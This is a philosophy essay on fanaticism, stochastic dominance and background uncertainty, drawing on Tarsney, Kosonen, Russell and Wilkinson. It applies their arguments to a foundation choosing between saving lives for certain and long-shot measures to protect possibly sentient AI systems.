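If nothing else in the world is uncertain, someone who discards the very top of the distribution should save the ten lives. With background uncertainty, a success takes up part of the discarded top, so an equally probable slice of ordinary very good totals counts again. By our calculation, with a background scale of 10^9 LE and a threshold of one in a million, the policy counts as a gain of about 13 LE, which narrowly beats ten lives. With a threshold of one in 10,000, it counts as about 8.5 LE and loses. Both thresholds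 are far above the policy's actual chance of success, and nobody has a good reason for choosing one over the other.

Barrett identifies a related weakness in tail discounting. Suppose there is already a 1 per cent chance that our descendants will treat digital minds well whatever the foundation does, and that this would bring the same 10^20 LE. An outcome that good no longer lies in the tail, so tail discounting gives full weight to the extra one-in-a-billion chance that the policy adds. The foundation must then fund the policy, even though its funding is no more likely to achieve anything than before.

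To avoid this, Barrett favours applying the threshold to the difference a choice makes, compared with what would have happened anyway. Under that rule, the foundation declines the policy whatever the background. But the rule conflicts with the weak claim. Once the background's scale is above about 10^10 LE, the policy dominates the health programme as a gamble on the whole world, yet a donor who follows the rule still chooses the health programme. She must therefore hold that dominance does not apply to whole worlds, which is a much bigger commitment than disliking long shots.

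Discounting also has more general problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people who discount the tails are open to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave them certainly worse off. Small chances can also add up over many choices, so ignoring each one means giving up a likely success. This second problem is smaller than usual for measures for AI systems, because their successes depend on a shared fact.

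Barrett's case does not depend on any particular rule. He argues that the arguments for fanaticism either count against only some moderate theories or raise problems that fanatics face too, so they give us little reason to abandon the commonsense view. This is a fair defence for someone who starts out confident that fanaticism is absurd. It does less for someone who starts out undecided, since a problem that both sides share does not favour the moderate either.

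### A lottery among ten billion people

One argument for taking the long shot does not assume that we should be risk-neutral about the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a general version, which we can adapt to the long-run policy. Suppose ten billion people are in danger and the foundation can save ten of them, chosen by lot, so each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being saved. Alternatively, it can take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all ten billion, with a small extra benefit for each. Each person has better prospects with the second option.

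If what is better for each person is better overall, the foundation should choose the second option. If it also makes no difference whether a lottery or circumstance picks the ten, then ten certain lives are worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly more than ten billion. The policy offers the same chance of a payoff ten billion times larger.

A cautious foundation can resist the argument's first step by saying that the lottery is sure to save ten people, that the alternative will almost certainly save nobody, and that this matters even though no individual has reason to prefer the lottery. This is coherent, but it means overruling everyone whose life is at stake for the sake of a feature of the group's prospects that none of them would choose for themselves. I find this more troubling for those who decline the policy than anything in the expected value calculations. The encyclopedia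 entry adds that the argument on its own establishes only a weak form of fanaticism. Even someone who maximizes expected average welfare, with a limit on how good a life can be, could accept it.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues against the opposite extreme. He holds that the intuition that we should not give up sure goods for tiny chances of vastly greater ones is untenable in its full generality. It conflicts with a minimal dominance principle, the principle that any outcome can be made better or worse, and acyclicity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. He can argue from this to a weak version of fanaticism only by adding significantly more contentious premises. Someone who thinks the foundation is permitted either to fund the long-run policy or to decline it is not committed to either extreme.

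## Whether distant welfare should affect a local decision

Suppose a census of the universe told the foundation exactly how much welfare exists apart from anything its grant might do. The census would contain no information about the AI systems that the near-term measure would protect, or about the measure's chance of working. Yet the grant would go from compulsory to optional, because dominance required it only while the foundation was uncertain about this background welfare. It seems absurd that learning about galaxies nobody can reach could end a duty to protect a machine in a nearby data centre.

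Tarsney raises this objection to his own view. On that view, whether someone must take a risk in a life-or-death situation can depend on her uncertainty about beings she will never interact with, perhaps beyond the observable universe. This dependence is narrower than it first sounds, because only the uncertainty matters, not the amount of welfare. If the foundation learned that a remote galaxy held exactly a trillion more happy beings than it had assumed, its decision would not change, because the news would raise both options' totals equally.

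### From Methuselah's box to the foundation's grant

Tarsney's defence starts with the case of Methuselah, for whom the magic box made a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 happy years stochastically dominate a guaranteed 100. The results of the choice and the box are summed within a single life, so if the gamble gives him 1,500 happy years and the box takes away 2,000, he lives 500 unhappy years.

Tarsney's next example is Alice, a utilitarian who can either do as much good as 100 happy years for certain or take a 0.1 chance of doing as much good as 1,500. Her beliefs about welfare in the rest of the universe follow the same distribution as the number in Methuselah's box. A utilitarian doesn't care whether welfare falls in one life or many, nearby or far away, so if Methuselah ought to gamble, Alice ought to as well. The last example is Bob, who recognizes many kinds of reasons. Tarsney argues that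 if Bob's reasons add up to an overall strength, and his uncertainty about the rest of the sum has the same shape, the gamble gives him a better chance of acting on reasons of any given strength.

The move from Methuselah to Alice is less secure than it looks, because Methuselah lives all the years in his total himself, while the total in Alice's case is spread across different individuals. If she takes the safe option, somebody is certain to get the 100 years whatever the galaxies contain. If that guarantee was her reason for playing safe, the background does not affect it. Tarsney can answer that a utilitarian has no such reason, since she values the guarantee only for what it adds to the total. This is right about Alice, but it gives people who aren't utilitarians no reason to agree with her.

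Bob's case has a similar gap because it assumes that distant welfare is part of what makes his action worth choosing. Bob might instead think that rescuing someone is no more worthwhile in a happy universe than in a miserable one. His uncertainty about the universe would then not be uncertainty about his reasons for acting.

Another way to test the defence is to suppose that Methuselah opens the box before he chooses. Whatever number he sees, he again faces a choice between a sure 100 years and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500, now added to a known amount, and neither option dominates. So he must gamble while the box is shut, even though he knows that he would be free to decline the gamble if he opened it, whatever it contained.

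This is easier to accept once we give Methuselah a definite attitude to risk. Suppose he wants more happy years only until his total reaches some target. If the box leaves him more than 1,000 years short, he prefers the gamble, because 100 years would not get him far. If it leaves him less than 1,000 years short, he prefers the sure thing. If his target is at the centre of the box's distribution, the first case has a probability of about 45 per cent and the second about 5 per cent. In the remaining cases he has already reached the target and doesn't care. So it is sensible for him to gamble while the box is shut.

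The contents of the box matter to this Methuselah because he is cautious about his total, and whether he should gamble depends on how large that total already is. Someone neutral about risk would take the gamble whatever the box held. So anyone who finds it absurd that distant welfare should affect a local decision has some reason to be neutral about risk, and philosophers have developed this idea into formal arguments for fanaticism.

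### How ignoring distant lives leads to fanaticism

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out several of these arguments premise by premise. One uses a principle called Simple Separability, which applies to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It says that one prospect for what happens nearby is better than another if and only if it is still better after we add the same prospect for what happens far away to both. Together with stochastic dominance, this implies fanaticism.

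In a small example, the health programme saves one life for certain, and the AI measure has a 0.4 chance of doing as much good as saving three lives. A distant planet has an uncertain population, and it is empty exactly when the measure would succeed.

| | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Health programme | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI measure | 3 | 0 | 0 |
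| Planet and health programme | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Planet and AI measure | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Either choice guarantees a total of at least 1. The AI measure gives a 0.7 chance of at least 2 and a 0.4 chance of 3, while the health programme gives chances of 0.6 and 0.3, so the measure stochastically dominates the programme. But the foundation's choice doesn't affect the planet, so by Simple Separability the measure must also be better when we leave the planet out.

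The same construction works for any probability p, however small, because we can imagine a suitable planet for each. Kosonen imagines a planet that is empty with probability p and otherwise has a population from 1 to n, where each number has the same probability q, slightly lower than p. The long shot yields n + 1 lives when the planet is empty. If p is one in 5 million, n can be 5 million, so a prize of 5,000,001 lives is enough. That is one more life than the long shot needs to match the sure life in expected value.

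Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument that assumes less than dominance, which Russell (2023) states as a theorem in *On two arguments for fanaticism*. Its main premise is that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. Suppose one nearby prospect gives N lives with probability p, and another gives only n lives with a much smaller probability q, in different circumstances. Suppose also that a distant galaxy contains n lives exactly when the first prospect yields its N lives. The first combination then gives n + N lives with probability p, and the second gives n lives with probability p + q. By separability, the first combination is still better, so it is an improvement to accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. The devil offers the dying man this kind of trade, and enough such trades lead to fanaticism.

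In both arguments the distant population is correlated with the nearby gamble. Someone might accept Simple Separability only for distant prospects independent of the gamble. Then the construction fails because, with finitely many possible backgrounds, the worst total under the long shot is always lower than the worst total under the sure thing. The agent with utility −e^(−tx), from the discussion of normal backgrounds, obeys dominance and this restricted principle, and she is not fanatical about gains.

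She is fanatical about losses, though, because her utility is bounded above but not below. She could decline a long shot at creating blissful digital minds, but she would have to accept any sure finite loss to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of sufficiently vast machine suffering. The restriction is also hard to justify. If distant lives are irrelevant because nobody here can affect them, they are just as irrelevant when they are correlated with the gamble, and a shared fact such as whether machines are sentient would produce that correlation.

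### A contradiction between separability and dominance

Kosonen does not think the argument from Simple Separability succeeds. If we allow prospects with infinitely many outcomes, separability contradicts dominance. Russell traces the proof to Seidenfeld and colleagues (2009) and its use in population ethics to Goodsell (2021).

The proof uses a St Petersburg game that creates 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. A "short" version creates one life fewer in every case, so dominance ranks the full game above it. Suppose there are two full games, one here and one in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing the game here with a short one makes things worse, and then replacing the distant one makes things worse again. By transitivity, two full games are better than two short ones.

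However, we can link the games so that this is impossible. We toss a dime until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, both full games create 2^n lives. We also toss a penny once to decide which short game creates a single life. The other short game creates 2 × 2^n − 1 lives. Each short game still has the right odds, with a one-half chance of 1 life, a one-quarter chance of 3, a one-eighth chance of 7 and so on. If the dime takes three tosses, for example, the full games create 8 + 8 lives and the short games create 1 + 15. The totals are equal however the coins fall, so dominance implies that the two pairs are equally good.

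Russell concludes that either separability is false or the number of lives is not all that matters. He and Kosonen doubt that anyone can keep separability for finite prospects alone, since the reason for believing it, that distant events are irrelevant, does not depend on how many outcomes a prospect has. A fanatic might reply that many principles hold for finite sums but fail for infinite ones. That is true of mathematics, but it does not explain why distant welfare should start to matter when the number of possible outcomes becomes infinite. Someone who accepts Tarsney's argument for very heavy tails also cannot dismiss prospects with infinitely many outcomes as curiosities, because her own uncertainty about the universe is one of them.

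### What the foundation would choose if it knew

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One is that the ranking of options must sometimes depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Parfit made a similar objection to the view that we should maximize average welfare, because it implies that whether to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

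Wilkinson's Indology Objection brings in what we would think if we learned more. In Kosonen's reconstruction, the argument uses stochastic dominance and two other principles:

- **Background Independence.** If we know exactly what happens far away, adding it to both options never changes which is better.
- **Negative Reflection.** If one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better before we know the answer.

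For any p, there is an independent background that makes a long shot with a large enough prize dominate the sure thing. If the sure thing is ten lives and p is one in 5 million, a Laplace background with a scale slightly above 50 million LE is enough. Since the long shot is better while the background total is unknown, Negative Reflection implies that, for at least one possible total, it would still be better if the foundation learned that total. Background Independence then lets us remove the known total from both sides, so the long shot is better than the sure thing even without the background. The argument doesn't depend on the foundation's actual uncertainty, because it needs only a suitable background that someone could have.

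Kosonen and Russell point out that the premises cannot all be true, because Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. Suppose a fanatic can choose between a St Petersburg game and an improved game that always creates one more life. By Dominance, the improved game is better. But a fanatic who accepts Dominance thinks that a ticket for the ordinary game is better than any finite prize. So however many lives the improved game turned out to create, she would rather have the ordinary ticket. By Negative Reflection, the improved game is therefore not better, which contradicts Dominance.

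The conflict can cost her money. Suppose she holds the improved ticket and knows that once she sees the result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for an ordinary ticket. So she pays $50 in advance to avoid the offer. She has then paid to keep a ticket she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Russell finds neither of the two arguments for fanaticism persuasive and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. He argues that general principles of separability and reflection count against it, while restricted versions, combined with stronger assumptions, count in its favour. He writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange." Kosonen reports one of Russell's positive results, that a related reflection principle, together with dominance and Background Independence, implies fanaticism about gains or about losses. The exponential agent is fanatical about losses.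 In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be justified despite Russell's and Goodsell's objections.

### What it costs to keep the long shot optional

These results show what someone has to give up to decline a long shot no matter how large the prize is, but they don't settle whether fanaticism is true.

| Why the foundation may decline | What it gives up |
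|---|---|
| Dominance is the only requirement on choice | Negative Reflection |
| It has a fixed, bounded utility function over total welfare | Background Independence |
| It cares only about the difference its grant makes | Dominance as a rule for ranking whole worlds |

Under Tarsney's strong claim, the foundation is in the same position as Methuselah with the shut box. It must fund a measure even though it would be free to decline if it learned the total, whatever the total was. A fanatic who accepts dominance also violates Negative Reflection, so she cannot use that principle to argue that her own view is better. But her violations involve prospects like the St Petersburg game, while Tarsney's foundation can violate the principle in any ordinary choice that its background uncertainty settles.

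A foundation with a bounded utility function obeys Negative Reflection, but a known fact about distant welfare can change its mind. It might prefer ten certain lives to the policy if it learned that the universe was already very good, and the policy if it learned that the universe was dreadful. This seems the least serious of the three drawbacks for anyone who already ranks whole worlds. The dependence is understandable because it comes from caution about totals, as it did for the Methuselah with a target, and the foundation keeps the same attitude to risk throughout.

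Giving up dominance is a much larger concession. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell argues that the usual formulation of the principle is wrong when outcomes have infinite or incommensurable values. That argument doesn't help here, because every outcome in the foundation's model is a finite number of LE. The only good reason to give up dominance for whole worlds is that one doesn't think choices should be about whole worlds.

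### When total welfare is only one reason among several

Tarsney's argument also applies to people who give total welfare only some weight, as long as their other reasons simply add to it. Giving total welfare less weight often doesn't weaken the requirement.

Suppose the foundation gives each LE of impartial welfare a weight of one hundredth. If only strangers' welfare is at stake in the choice between the health programme and the AI measure, the weight reduces the sure gain, the prize and the background uncertainty by the same factor. The threshold depends only on their ratios, so it does not change, however small the weight.

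The result changes if the foundation has special ties to one side. Suppose the health programme serves its own community, whose members count at full weight, while the machines count as strangers. The requirement threshold becomes a hundred times higher, so the long-run policy is compulsory only from a scale of about 10^12 LE, up from about 10^10 LE. The near-term measure's expected value falls from 50 LE to 0.5 LE, against 10 LE for the health programme, and with a wide background the foundation must decline it. Conversely, a company that thinks it has special duties to systems it created might count them at full weight and human strangers at less, which would make the near-term measure harder to refuse.

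All of this assumes that the strengths of different reasons can be added together. The theorems don't cover a foundation that treats a promise as binding however much good it could do by breaking it, or one that uses total welfare only to break ties. Tarsney acknowledges that his assumptions about mixed theories are significant, but he cannot see how any plausible weakening of them would undermine his conclusion.

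### When only some beings count

Tarsney also considers "parochial" agents, who care only about a limited group such as a family, a nation, the present generation or life that originated on Earth. He argues that their uncertainty is still usually large compared with the stakes of everyday choices. Whether that uncertainty is large enough for the AI measures depends on the size of the group.

Suppose the foundation is uncertain by 0.01 LE about the average value of the human lives in its group, which includes the ten people the health programme would save. The IQR is then about 0.01 LE times the number of people in the group. The near-term measure becomes compulsory at an IQR of about 2,800 LE, or a group of about 280,000 people.

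| Whose welfare counts | IQR (LE) | Near-term measure | Long-run policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's 5,000 staff and its present AI systems | 50 | Optional | Must decline |
| A country of 60 million people and the AI systems it uses | 600,000 | Must fund | Must decline |
| Everyone now alive and all present AI systems | 80 million | Must fund | Must decline |
| All life originating on Earth, including future machines | 1 billion | Must fund | Optional |
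| All human beings, but no machines | 1 billion | Must decline | Must decline |

In the last row, a measure that helps only machines has no value. The long-run policy also has no value for the groups in the first three rows, because the minds it would help do not exist yet. These widths leave out the foundation's uncertainty about the welfare of machines. Including it would widen the background, but much of that uncertainty depends on whether machines are sentient, so we cannot treat it as independent of the gamble.

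The fourth group in the table excludes every being in other galaxies that does not come from Earth, yet the near-term measure remains compulsory. Most of the width in that row comes from people who have already died. So the original objection would apply better to ancient Egypt than to distant galaxies, but in that form it has less force against someone who thinks past lives still count towards how good the world is. Leaving out the past does not free the foundation either, because the people now alive are enough to make the near-term measure compulsory.

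On parochial views, therefore, whether machines count matters much more than the width of the background. A government that counts sentient AI systems within its borders among those it must protect can be as firmly bound to fund the near-term measure as a utilitarian who cares about the whole universe. If it counts only its citizens, no evidence about sentience will give it a reason to fund the measure unless protecting the machines also helps people.

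### When only the difference counts

If someone cares only about the difference she makes, background welfare doesn't affect her decision, and neither option dominates the other. Hers is the only one of the three views in the table of costs that fully treats distant welfare as irrelevant, because she ignores it even when it is correlated with her gamble.

It lets her decline the near-term measure when a whole-world foundation would have to fund it. It also lets her fund the weaker version, with d at 0.01 and an expected value of 5 LE, when a whole-world foundation with a wide background would have to choose the health programme. Her decision then depends on her attitude to risk, which hardly matters for a foundation that ranks worlds.

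Someone who is cautious about total welfare may want the measure as insurance against a billion LE of machine suffering. But if she is cautious about the difference she herself makes, she will prefer to save ten lives, because a grant for the measure will almost certainly achieve nothing. If she still takes precautions on behalf of possible AI patients, she must have another reason, such as a willingness to take risks with her own grant or a duty not to leave them in danger.

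Groups of such donors can also do worse than they would like. Suppose a million donors each choose between saving one life for certain and an independent one-in-a-million chance of a billion LE. Each may reasonably save the life, and together they save a million. If they all took the gamble instead, they would have a 63 per cent chance of at least a billion LE. A donor who cares about what the group achieves, not only about her own part, would have a strong reason to join in the gamble.

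That reason is weaker for machine sentience, because the long shots may all depend on the same fact. The donors can then reasonably disagree about whether a chance that never exceeds q is worth a million certain lives.
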